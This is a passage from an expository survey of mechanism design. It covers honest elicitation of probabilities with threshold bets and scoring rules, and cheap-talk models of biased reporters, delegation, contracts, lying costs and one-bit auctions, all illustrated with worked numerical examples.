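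The theorem holds because the expected pay from each answer is a linear function of the forecaster's probabilities. The squared distance from a belief to a site also has a quadratic part, but this part is the same for every site and cancels when we compare sites. Choosing the site with the smallest adjusted distance is therefore the same as choosing the highest of several linear functions, which is what a forecaster does when she maximises her expected pay.

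For a yes-or-no event, the triangle becomes a line from 0 to 1, and a power diagram divides that line into intervals. Threshold reporting is therefore the only kind of multiple-choice question about p that the company can get honest answers to in this way.

Every cell of a power diagram is convex, which means that it contains every belief on the straight line between any two of its beliefs. With three or more outcomes, however, convex cells don't always form a power diagram. Suppose a ski resort asks the forecaster to answer "snow" if she gives it at least a 50% chance, and otherwise to name the likelier of sun and rain. All three cells are convex. When she gives snow exactly a 50% chance, "snow" must have the same expected pay as "sun" if sun is likelier than rain, and the same as "rain" if rain is likelier. Since expected pay is linear in her beliefs, each tie extends to every belief that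 gives snow a 50% chance, so all three answers tie there. The difference in expected pay between "sun" and "rain" can then depend only on the probability of snow. Whenever that probability is below 50%, the same one of these two answers pays at least as well, even if she thinks the other outcome is likelier.

The resort can solve this by asking whether snow has at least a 50% chance and whether sun is more likely than rain, and paying for each answer separately. It then has to ask about sun and rain even when she expects snow. For more complicated questions, Borgwardt and Frongillo provide a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, to check whether the cells form a power diagram. If they do, it also finds sites and weights, and the payments follow from those.

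### Questions that cannot be made honest

The company may want to know how uncertain the test result is, regardless of whether success or failure is more likely. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Suppose the form asks whether the variance is above 0.09 and offers two answers, "high" and "low". "Low" is correct if p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so its cell is not convex.

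No payment based on a single test result can guarantee honest answers to this question. The expected pay for each answer at p = 0.5 is the average of its expected pay at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. So if "low" pays at least as well as "high" at those two points, it also does at 0.5, where the correct answer is "high".

The company can fix the question by offering three answers, "below 10%", "10% to 90%" and "above 90%", with bets at 0.1 and 0.9. It can then treat both the first and last answers as "low". The specialist also reveals which result she expects, even if the company has no use for that information.

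The same problem arises for quantities with many possible values, such as the number of hours the system will need. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that no scoring rule can elicit a variance directly, but that it can be calculated from two averages that scoring rules can elicit. The company asks for the expected number of hours and the expected square of that number, then subtracts the square of the first answer from the second. If she thinks 2 hours and 6 hours are equally likely, her answers are 4 and 20, and the variance is 4. Frongillo and Kash also show that no scoring rule can elicit the shortest interval that contains, say, 90% of her probability. The company can instead ask for two numbers of hours, one that she thinks the system has a 5% chance of staying below and one that she thinks it has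 a 95% chance of staying below.

Another repair is to observe the outcome twice. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, point out that half the squared difference between two independent results equals the variance on average. For a yes-or-no test, this is one half if the results differ and zero if they agree. The company can run the test twice and attach a bet to the answer "high" that pays $0.41 if the results differ and costs $0.09 if they agree. On average, the bet is worth the variance, p(1 − p), minus 0.09, so she wants it exactly when the variance is above 0.09. More generally, the boundaries between cells must be straight with one observation but can be curved with several. Two observations are still not enough to elicit some quantities, such as the fourth central moment, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean.

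This method assumes that the two results are independent and that she knows the probability behind them. Suppose instead that she is sure the system will either always succeed or always fail, and thinks both are equally likely. To her, a single result has a variance of 0.25, but two results will always agree, so she earns more by answering "low". The bet pays her for predicting how much the results vary between runs, which is different from how unsure she is.

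### One random threshold per person

A company surveying many people may be able to ask each only one yes-or-no question. If it asks everyone whether their probability is above one half, it learns how many are above that threshold but not how far. It learns more by using a random threshold for each person.

For each person, the company draws a number c between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and asks only whether her probability p is above c. It pays her with the bet at c. Since c falls below p with probability p, she answers "yes" with probability p. The share of "yes" answers is therefore an unbiased estimate (right on average) of people's average probability, which is simply p if everyone has the same p.

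The random-threshold question is related to a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 for learning a seller's lowest acceptable price. The seller names a price, the experimenter draws another at random, and she sells at the random price if it is at least as high as hers. If she names too high a price, she may miss a good sale, and if she names one too low, she may have to accept a bad one. Edi Karni applied a similar idea to probabilities in 2009. The agent names a probability p, and the experimenter then draws c at random. If c is below p, she wins a prize if the event happens. Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability c. With the random-threshold question, the experimenter draws c first, so the agent only has to compare her belief with c instead of working out an exact number.

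The drawback is a noisy estimate. Each answer has a variance of p(1 − p), so 25 answers at p = 0.3 give a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/25), or about 0.09.

More boxes reduce the noise. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, consider a university that wants to predict how many admitted applicants will accept. If it uses three equal boxes and every applicant's probability is 0.3, they all tick the lowest box. The university reads this as 0.17, and asking more applicants doesn't reduce the error. Kahng and colleagues instead shift the boundaries by a random amount for each person. With three boxes, the two boundaries are 0.5 apart, and the university reads the boxes as 0, 0.5 and 1. An applicant whose probability is 0.3 has a 60% chance of falling in the middle box and a 40% chance of falling in the lowest, so the average reading is 0.3.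 With 25 answers, the standard error is about 0.05. With two boxes, the method is the same as the random-threshold question.

Kahng and colleagues prove that when nothing is known in advance about people's probabilities, no other method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster as the number of people or boxes grows. A university that knows roughly how the probabilities are distributed does better on average with fixed boxes fitted to that distribution.

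The random-threshold question works badly for rare events, because almost every threshold is far above the probabilities that matter. Suppose 25 people all put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000. The chance that all of them answer "no" is 97.5%, and the company would get the same result almost every time if they believed 1 in 100,000. The company would need about 4,000 answers to reduce the standard error to half the true probability.

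Drawing thresholds so that each factor of ten between 1 in 100,000 and 1 is equally likely would work better. The share of "yes" answers then measures the logarithm of the probability. If everyone's probability is 1 in 1,000, 40% of people would answer "yes" on average, and with 25 answers, one standard error is a factor of about three. If people's probabilities differ, the result estimates their geometric mean instead of their ordinary average. The stakes also need to be much larger, because someone whose probability is 1 in 2,000 loses only a twentieth of a cent on average by wrongly accepting a $1 bet at 1 in 1,000.

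### Paying for effort

So far we have assumed that the specialist knows her own probability, but she may need to work to find it. With a stake of $1,000 on the threshold of one half, picking the right side is worth only $10 to her if her probability is 0.49, and the gain shrinks to zero as her probability approaches the threshold. She has little reason to spend a day finding out whether the figure is 0.49 or 0.51. This does little harm if the company's own decision depends on the same threshold. If a delay costs $5 million and a harmful release costs $10 million, choosing wrongly at 0.49 costs the company only $100,000 on average.

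The company should worry more about skipped work that could have changed her probability a lot. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the payment that best motivates such work. In their model, the principal and the agent share a starting belief, and the agent either does a fixed piece of work that may change her belief or does nothing. The payment has a fixed minimum and maximum, since otherwise the principal could motivate almost any work by scaling up the payments. The best payment maximises the difference between the agent's expected pay with the work and without it.

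Suppose the company and the specialist both start with a probability of 0.4 that the system will succeed, and a week of tests would move the specialist's probability to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances. The company can pay between $0 and $3,000. Under the best scheme, it asks only whether her probability is above or below 0.4. If she answers "above", she gets $3,000 if the system succeeds and $500 if it fails. If she answers "below", she gets nothing if it succeeds and $2,500 if it fails. Without the tests, either answer pays $1,500 on average. With them, the correct answer pays $2,000 on average, so doing the tests raises her average payment by $500.

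Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is best whatever the possible results of the work. They call it V-shaped because a graph of the agent's expected pay against her belief is a V with its lowest point at the starting belief. Wu and Hartline (2024) observe in *Elicitation GPT* that the rule amounts to asking whether her mean is higher or lower than the prior mean.

A bet gives her a reason to do the work only if the work could change whether she wants the bet. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 would give her no reason to run the tests, because they would leave her probability at 0.2 or 0.6, both below the threshold. The V-shaped rule puts all the stakes on one threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, and she gets $3,000 for choosing the right side and nothing for the wrong one, the tests are worth $300 to her. The quadratic rule, which turns the Brier score into a payment, spreads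 the stakes across all thresholds, so the tests are worth only $120. If she values her week at between $120 and $300, only the V-shaped rule gives her enough reason to run them.

The gap is wider when the work is expected to reveal less. If the work would move her belief from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55, the V-shaped rule gives her twenty times as strong an incentive as the quadratic rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the possible movement shrinks. However, the company can place the V correctly only if it knows her starting belief. If it doesn't, the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best worst-case guarantee.

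The threshold that best motivates effort may not be the one the company needs for its decision. If the company would delay only when her probability is above 0.5, learning that it is above 0.4 isn't enough, because it might be 0.45. The company can put most of the stake on the bet at 0.4 and a small part on a second bet at 0.5. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that mixing in a very small amount of a rule that rewards exact reports barely weakens the incentive.

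When the company has several questions, paying for each one separately can be wasteful. Suppose it asks six yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of either answer, and a week of work has a one-in-six chance of settling each. If the company can pay at most $600 and splits it equally among the questions, the work raises the agent's expected pay by $50. Li and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose, after the work, which question counts. She has a 67% chance of settling at least one, so the work now raises her expected pay by about $200, with the same $600 maximum. But her pay then depends on a single result, which makes it a noisier measure of how well she did.

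### When the assumptions fail

To make these payments, the company must be able to observe the outcome for every box but one. On the four-box form, "below 1%" pays nothing either way, so the company can skip the test if she ticks it. It can exempt "above 50%" instead by subtracting that box's payment for success from every box's payment for success, and doing the same for failure. This may help if the company would respond to "above 50%" by delaying the release and never running the test. Exempting two boxes doesn't work, because each would pay a fixed sum and she would always prefer the larger one.

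If nobody will ever observe the outcome, the company can compare people's answers with each other. In Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues' *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, each respondent answers the question and also does a second task that can be scored, such as predicting other people's answers. Her pay depends on her own score and on the scores of the people who chose the same answer. If people who share an opinion also tend to make similar predictions, she will expect those who share her real opinion to score best, so she will expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This can reward an honest opinion, but it does not protect against a mistake that everyone shares.

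The calculations above also assume that she is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about her average pay. Suppose she puts the chance of success at 0.6, and the bet at one half would win or lose her $500. The bet is worth $100 on average, but someone who dislikes risk may turn it down and tick "10% to 50%". The company can solve this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. On the four-box form, adding 0.61 to each payment and dividing by 3 gives numbers between 0 and 1, which can serve as probabilities of winning. At p = 0.3, the correct box then gives her a 36.7% chance of the prize and each neighbouring box gives 30%. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning will tick the correct box, however much she dislikes risk. The method can still fail for someone who prefers known odds to unknown ones.

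Another option is to present the thresholds as separate choices and pay for only one, drawn at random, so that the respondent has no reason to balance one bet against another. *Coarse Preference Elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019) shows that, in a standard model of choice under uncertainty, if any mechanism can get honest answers to a coarse question about preferences, so can a list of choices with one drawn for payment.

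Finally, the specialist must have no other interest in her answer or in the result. If she owns shares that would gain $5,000 from an early release, a bet worth $100 to her will not stop her from ticking a low box. The payments themselves also give her a small interest in the result. On the four-box form, ticking "above 50%" earns her $3 more if the system succeeds than if it fails, so with larger stakes she should not run the test herself.

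## Reporters with a stake in the decision

Suppose the company again has to decide how many extra security staff to hire, but it can't base the specialist's pay on a test result because none will arrive in time. As before, the ideal number is 100p, where p is her probability, and the company loses $100 times the square of the difference between the number it hires and the ideal. The specialist will run the new team, and everyone knows she wants it to have five more people than the company does.

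If her probability is 0.30, the company would want to hire 30 people, but she wants 35. If the company took her reports at face value, she would say 0.35. A company that expected this would subtract 0.05 from whatever she said, so she would say 0.40, and the company would have to subtract more. The company therefore can't rely on exact figures from her, but it can rely on broad ranges, because claiming a much higher range would get her far more staff than she wants.

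### How a known bias limits the report

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information still reaches the principal. In the standard example of its model, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal chooses an action a and loses (a − p)², while the agent loses (a − p − b)². The agent's preferred action is therefore always higher than the principal's by b, which is called her bias. In the staffing example, a is the number of staff divided by 100, and b is 0.05.

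In every equilibrium, the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains her number. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.) The lengths of the intervals follow from what she wants at each boundary. Suppose one cell runs from r to s and the next from s to t. The principal's best guesses are the midpoints, (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2. An agent whose number is exactly s must be indifferent between them, so her favourite action, s + b, must lie halfway between the two:

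s + b = (r + 2s + t)/4, which gives t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

Each cell is therefore 4b longer than the one before it. If there are N cells and the first has length x, their lengths add up to Nx + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N cells are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three cells and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages carry information. The cells are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 long, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467, and the company hires about 7, 30 or 73 people.

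Weighting each cell's error of w²/12 by its length w and summing over the three cells gives the company an expected loss of 0.0159, or about $15,900, compared with 0.0833 with no report. Three equal cells would reduce the loss to 0.0093, but she wouldn't report honestly if they were used. Suppose the form has three equal boxes, and the company responds to them by hiring 17, 50 or 83 people. She prefers 50 to 17 as soon as she wants more than 33.3, so she ticks the middle box rather than the bottom one whenever p is above 0.283. Once the company realises this, it hires fewer people in response to each tick, and she moves her boundaries down again. The lower boundary falls from 0.333 to 0.283, then to 0.246, and eventually settles at 0.133.

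If the form starts with four equal boxes, the same process shrinks the range of values for the lowest one until she has no reason to tick it. The company would learn no more from a form with a hundred boxes than from one with three, because her incentives limit what she reports. It can learn more only if her preferences move closer to its own. With b = 0.01, for example, seven messages carry information.

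Longer conversations are a possible exception. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) point out in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that several rounds of talk can make new outcomes possible even when only one side has private information. The best protocol was unknown at the time, even for this simple example.

The model also has less informative equilibria. With b = 0.05, one has two cells, cut at 0.4. In another, the company ignores everything she says, so she has no reason to say anything meaningful. Before she learns p, both sides prefer the equilibrium with three cells, because her expected loss always exceeds the company's by b². Economists therefore usually assume that people play the most informative equilibrium, although the model doesn't imply this.

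### Handing over the decision

The company could instead let her decide how many people to hire. She would always hire five too many, which would cost the company $2,500, or b² = 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of what it loses by relying on her messages, and about what it would lose with an honest reporter and six equal boxes.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal prefers handing over control to talking as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. For the uniform example, the proof is short. The expected loss from talk with N cells is

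1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more cells, the second term alone is at least b², the loss from handing over the decision, so handing over is better whenever talk conveys any information. Talk can do so only if b is below 1/4, because two cells require 4b to be less than 1. Above that, the alternative is deciding alone, which gives a loss of 1/12. Handing over is still better until b² reaches 1/12, at b ≈ 0.289.

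| Bias (b) | Most messages that inform | Loss with talk | Loss from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

When the bias b is small, the loss from talk is roughly b/3. Halving the bias therefore halves that loss, but it reduces the loss from handing over the decision by three quarters.

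The company must really give up the decision, though. If she chooses 35 people, the company can work out that p is 0.30 and will be tempted to cut the number to 30. If she expects that, her choice becomes just another message, and she will exaggerate. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, give the same reason, that an agent who expects a veto distorts her choice again. But a veto can stop bad ideas from coming forward. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a model in which a veto beats full delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to drop low-quality projects she would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough.

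### What the comparison depends on

Instead of giving the specialist full discretion, the company could let her choose any number up to a cap. The best cap is 95 people, because she reaches it when p is above 0.9, and the company's ideal number averages 95 in that range. This cap lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.0025 under full discretion to 0.0023, but caps matter more when the conflict is large. If she wants 30 more people than the company does, full discretion gives an expected loss of 0.09, which is worse than deciding alone, while a cap of 70 reduces the loss to 0.054. Discretion with the best cap beats deciding alone for any b below one half. Unlike a veto, a cap doesn't depend on what she chooses, so she has no reason to disguise her choice.

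Dessein also identifies cases where the principal does best by handing control to an intermediary. Suppose again that the specialist wants 30 extra people, and a manager wants 15 extra. The specialist will tell the company nothing useful, but her wishes are close enough to the manager's that she will truthfully tell him whether p is above 0.2. If he then decides, the company's expected loss is 0.0658, of which 0.0225 comes from his bias. This loss is smaller than if the company decided alone or let the specialist decide, but larger than with the cap.

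An intermediary with no authority over the decision can also help. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister makes the decision after hearing from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official makes the junior's reports less precise, which weakens the junior's incentive to distort them. For some levels of conflict, this arrangement serves the minister better than handing over the decision.

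So far the company has known the specialist's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that if her bias depends on something only she knows, talk can become more informative and may beat handing her the decision. For example, suppose she is equally likely to want 25 more or 25 fewer people than the company does, and only she knows which. If the company asks whether it needs a large team or a small one, she says "large" when p is above 0.25 if she wants more people, and when p is above 0.75 if she wants fewer. The company can't correct for a bias whose direction it doesn't know, so it hires about 69 people if she says "large" and 31 if she says "small". Its expected loss is 0.048, against 0.0625 from handing her the decision. If the company had known that she wanted 25 more, it would have learned nothing from her answer.

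Talk works badly in the uniform example because there is always a slightly higher number that the specialist would like to claim. Suppose instead that she knows for certain whether the system can do the task, so p is either 0 or 1 and the ideal team has either no one or 100 people. She still wants five more people in each case, but five is far closer to 0 than to 100, so she tells the truth. Talk then costs the company nothing, while handing her the decision still costs $2,500.

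The thresholds also depend on the width of the range. If the company already knew that p was between 0.4 and 0.6, they would all shrink to a fifth of their size. Talk would be informative only if b were below 0.05, and handing over the decision would beat deciding alone only if b were below about 0.058. A specialist who wants five extra people is therefore a serious problem for a company that already knows p fairly well, though a minor one for a company that knows little about it.

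The model also takes the specialist's knowledge as given, whereas Deimen and Szalay study a case where the amount of information is a choice. In their equilibrium, one division honestly reports its conclusions, though not the observations behind them, and the other accepts the advice as given. The reports vary smoothly instead of falling into cells, and the outcome is the same as if the informed division had made the decision.

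Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested how people choose between talk and delegation in a laboratory game. A manager needs to pick one of three projects, but only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of the situations, both prefer the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite pays the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite pays the reverse, and a compromise pays each 80. The manager can hear a message from the worker and then decide, or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects.

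Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they didn't. Managers who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts, but the choice between listening and delegating showed no significant steady relationship with how well interests matched. Talk also conveyed more than it would in the pure-strategy equilibria, where nobody randomises. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who believe what they hear may explain this, because their presence gives even calculating workers a reason to keep messages meaningful. The game tests Dessein's result only indirectly, since its players' interests either match perfectly or clash, whereas Dessein's agent always wants a little more than the principal does.

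The company would have other reasons to decentralise if it could tie payments to the specialist's choices. Delegated contracting, in which she would hire and pay others herself, would add further reasons.

### Two divisions that must coordinate

Handing over decisions seems riskier when two people's choices have to fit together. Suppose a manufacturer sells in two regions, and each regional manager knows the local tastes. A design that suits one region may differ from the design that suits the other, but similar designs are cheaper to produce. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, the first region loses

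(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two designs, θ₁ is the region's taste and δ measures how much coordination matters. The second region's loss has the same form. Each manager puts a weight of λ on his own region's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, with λ between one half and 1. Tastes in each region are independent and uniformly distributed around zero.

Under centralisation, both managers report to headquarters, which cares equally about the two regions and chooses both designs. Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other, and then each chooses his own design. Nobody can commit to using the reports in a particular way, so all of this communication is cheap talk.

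A manager whose region has unusual tastes exaggerates to both headquarters and the other manager, but for different reasons. Headquarters pulls the two designs together more than he would like, so he overstates how unusual his region is. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more and responds less to his reports, which makes him exaggerate more. The other manager won't adjust her design to his as much as he would like, so he overstates how extreme his own design will be. As coordination becomes more important, she becomes more willing to match him, and he has less need to exaggerate.

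In equilibrium, the cells are tiny near the average taste and grow towards the extremes, because a manager with average tastes has no reason to exaggerate and his incentive grows with the distance from the average. There can be infinitely many cells, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender always wants more. The formulas of Alonso and colleagues give the share of the variance in local tastes that the listener still can't explain. For λ = 0.75, the shares are:

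| Importance of coordination (δ) | Headquarters listening | Other manager listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| No limit | 10% | 10% |

Headquarters always learns more, because its aims are closer to each manager's than the managers' aims are to each other. But this advantage disappears as coordination becomes all-important. So decentralisation is better for every finite δ above zero if λ is below 17/28 (about 0.61). It is also better for any λ above one half if δ is small enough, because headquarters adapts the designs to local tastes less well and poor coordination does little harm. Centralisation is better only if the managers are biased enough and coordination is important enough, and even then the gain can be small. With λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, centralisation reduces the total expected loss by about 1.5%.

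General Motors under Alfred Sloan worked somewhat like the decentralised version. In 1923, Sloan set up a technical committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the division managers kept full authority over their own operations. The model assumes that the divisions are alike and communicate only once, but Alonso and colleagues find that decentralisation can still outperform centralisation when the divisions differ in their need for coordination or, to a limited extent, in size.

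### Combining talk with a few contract clauses

Blume, Deimen and Inoue (2021), in *Contracts versus Communication*, study a principal who can't write a complete contract but can write a few clauses. The principal learns the facts only after hiring an agent to act on them, and is therefore the one who reports. Each clause names an interval of possible facts and the action the agent must take if the facts fall within it. A court can check this afterwards. For anything the contract leaves out, the principal can only send a message, and the agent decides what to do.

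Suppose the company hires a contractor to secure its network before it knows how serious next month's threat will be. The threat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The contractor wants to match the amount of work to the threat, while the company always wants 0.2 more. If they rely on talk, the company can credibly report only whether the threat is above 0.1, and its expected loss is 0.101. A single contract clause requiring 0.7 units of work whatever the threat reduces the company's expected loss to 0.083.

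The clause works better if it covers only threats between 0.25 and 0.75 and the contractor relies on the company's message for the rest. If the company says "low", he does 0.125 units of work, and if it says "high", he does 0.875. The company is most tempted to exaggerate when the threat is just below 0.25. It then wants almost 0.45 units of work, which is closer to 0.125 than to 0.875, so it still says "low". The expected loss falls to 0.033, because the clause specifies the right amount of work for the middle cases and separates the other cases so widely that the company no longer gains by lying about them.

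Blume and colleagues prove that whenever the best contract leaves room for informative talk, it places clauses between messages in this way. This also holds if the agent has the private information. They also find that the best contract covers every case if at least 1/(2b) clauses are available, and leaves some cases to talk otherwise. In the example, 1/(2b) is 2.5, so three clauses would be enough to replace talk. With b = 0.05, it would take ten. Clauses are therefore most useful when the two sides disagree a lot, since sides that nearly agree can leave most cases to talk.

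### When exaggeration is costly

Many people dislike lying, and a false report may also create legal risks or take work to support. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places such cases between cheap talk and models in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie.

Even a modest penalty for exaggerating can change the result completely. Suppose the specialist asks for a number of staff, still wants five more than the company does, and dislikes exaggerating. Her loss is the square of the gap between the team she gets and the team she wants, plus k times the square of her exaggeration. If k is one half, there is an equilibrium in which she always asks for ten more people than the company needs, and the company subtracts ten. When the company needs 30 people, she asks for 40 and gets 30. Asking for slightly more would bring her closer to the 35 she wants, but the added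 loss from exaggerating would offset the gain. The company learns p exactly, so talk is now better than handing over the decision.

In general, she exaggerates by 5/k people. A smaller k makes her exaggerate more, but the company can still work out the truth. This equilibrium disappears only when k is exactly zero, leaving at most the three messages from before. Lying lowers her payoff by 25/k, so a tiny dislike of lying leads to absurdly large requests and makes her much worse off. The equilibrium also requires a scale with no upper limit. On a form that stops at 100%, people with high numbers cannot exaggerate enough, and Kartik finds equilibria in which they pool at the top while people with lower numbers remain distinguishable.

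A principal that can commit to a mechanism can multiply the cost of lying by asking the same question many times. Deneckere and Severinov (2000), in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*, suggest requiring separate documents or having separate departments each request a report. If every false statement costs the specialist at least $50 and a lie would gain her $1,000, then 21 requests are enough to make lying unprofitable, while honest answers cost her nothing. This depends on their assumption that each lie costs the same however many she has already told, which may not hold if repeating a lie is easier than telling it the first time.

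In these models, the penalty for misreporting depends on the report's distance from the truth, but it may instead depend on the distance from a reference point that the receiver can't see. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, calls this reference point an anchor and gives the examples of an analyst's own valuation model and an auditor's internal score. He assumes that the penalty grows with distance from the anchor. Two specialists who assign the same probability but have different internal scores will find different reports easy to defend. If anchors vary continuously, so do the reports, and they fill an interval instead of collapsing into a few messages. Bertomeu partly assumes this result, because he considers only equilibria in which the receiver's response changes continuously with the report.

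The anchors may be inaccurate, which adds noise to the reports. Bertomeu shows that when the cost of moving away from the anchors is small but positive, the receiver can still learn almost everything in some equilibria. Senders inflate their reports so much that different facts lead to widely separated reports, and the noise in the anchors hardly matters. As in the staffing example, the senders bear the cost of this inflation. If the cost of moving away from the anchors is exactly zero, the model reduces to cheap talk.

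Bertomeu also considers reports that combine a free verbal label, such as "high risk", with a number tied to the anchor. When interests differ moderately, the receiver learns more from the combination than from either part alone. When interests are close, both sides do better with the label alone. The labels already divide the range finely, and adding the number shifts the boundaries between them, which loses more information than the number provides.

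## Several informed agents with few messages each

Payments make it much easier to learn from people who have a stake in the decision, as long as each person's private number is the value or cost of something to herself. The company can then set payments that make exaggerating unprofitable. If several people have such numbers, the company must decide what to ask each of them and whether one should hear another's answer before replying.

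### One bit from each bidder

Suppose Alice and Bob lead teams that want the company's test computers for the same week. The week is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them, in thousands of dollars. Every value is equally likely, and the two values are independent. The company wants to give the week to whoever values it more. The winner's value would average 2/3 if both reported their exact values, and 1/2 if the company tossed a coin.

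Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2007), in *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, worked out the best auction when each bidder can send only one bit. One intended use was routing internet traffic, where a bid might have to fit into a spare bit or two of a data packet. In their auction, Alice says "high" if her value is above 1/3, Bob says "high" if his is above 2/3, and Bob wins ties.

| Alice | Bob | Chance | Winner | Winner's average value | Price |
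|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2/9 | Bob | 1/3 | 0 |
| Low | High | 1/9 | Bob | 5/6 | 0 |
| High | Low | 4/9 | Alice | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| High | High | 2/9 | Bob | 5/6 | 2/3 |

Weighting the winner's average value in each row by that row's probability gives an overall average of 35/54, or about 0.648. No other auction with one bit per bidder gives a higher average, even if the bidders would follow any instructions the company gave them. In the best auction that treats the bidders alike, the company asks each whether their value is above 1/2 and tosses a coin if they give the same answer, which gives an average of 0.625.

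Each person's answer affects who wins in only one situation, and that situation determines their threshold. If Bob says "high", he wins whatever Alice says, so her answer matters only when he says "low". His value is then between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, so the company should prefer Alice exactly when her value is above 1/3. Bob's answer matters only when Alice says "high". Her value is then between 1/3 and 1 and averages 2/3, so his threshold is 2/3. Blumrosen and colleagues call such thresholds mutually centred. If Alice's threshold is a and Bob's is b, then a = b/2 and b = (1 + a)/2, and the only solution is a = 1/3 and b = 2/3.

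### Why identical bidders get different questions

When the company asks both bidders about 1/2, the wrong person can win only if both values are in the same half. If it instead asks Alice about 1/3 and Bob about 2/3, the wrong person can win only if both values are in the same third. For example, if Alice says "high" and Bob says "low", Alice wins. This is a mistake only if Bob's value is higher than hers, and then both values must lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

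When two values fall in the same segment of width w, the winner is chosen without further information, so its average value is the segment's midpoint. The higher of the two values is on average w/6 above that midpoint, and this difference is the average loss in such cases. With thirds, each of the three segments contains both values with probability 1/9, so the overall expected loss is 3 × 1/9 × 1/18 = 1/54. With halves, it is 2 × 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/24, more than twice as much.

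Asking the bidders different questions also favors Bob, who gains about $204 on average after paying, compared with about $148 for Alice. The company can make this fair in advance by tossing a coin to assign the roles, but it then has to tell the bidders the result.

### Why honesty costs nothing extra

The prices in the table make an honest answer best for each bidder, whatever the other says. If Bob says "low", Alice can win by saying "high" and paying 1/3, which she wants to do exactly when her value is above 1/3. If he says "high", she loses and pays nothing whatever she says. Bob gets the week free if Alice says "low". If she says "high", he can win by saying "high" and paying 2/3, which is worthwhile only if his value is above 2/3.

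In general, the winner pays the lowest value at which she would still have won, given the other answers. This rule works whenever a higher answer never reduces a bidder's chance of winning. The company already knows the thresholds and the answers, so it can calculate the price without asking more questions. Blumrosen and colleagues note that this holds for any simultaneous protocol in which each bidder has a single private number and the company could get honest answers with unlimited messages.

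A company that wants to maximize revenue can use similar thresholds. With one bit per bidder, its best plan is to offer the week to Bob for 0.625, then to Alice for 0.5 if he refuses, and to keep it if both refuse. This earns 0.391 on average, compared with 0.417 with unlimited messages. Charging both bidders the same price earns at most 0.385 on average.

### More answers and more bidders

If each bidder can choose among k answers, the best thresholds for Alice and Bob alternate. With four answers, Alice's are 1/7, 3/7 and 5/7, and Bob's are 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7. In general, their thresholds together make 2k − 1 equal segments, and the loss is 1/(6(2k − 1)²). The best symmetric auction has k segments and a loss of 1/(6k²).

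| Answers per bidder (k) | Loss in the best auction | Loss in the best symmetric auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.0185 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0185 |
| 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0104 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 0.0026 |

Different questions with two possible answers each therefore do as well as identical questions with three possible answers each. For large k, using different questions reduces the loss to about a quarter of the loss with identical questions.

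Blumrosen and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of bidders with independent values, the loss can shrink in proportion to 1/k², whatever the distributions. With well-chosen cells, the chance that the two highest values share a cell is roughly proportional to 1/k, and so is the average loss when they do, so multiplying the two gives the 1/k² rate. The squared error of a single honest report also falls at this rate.

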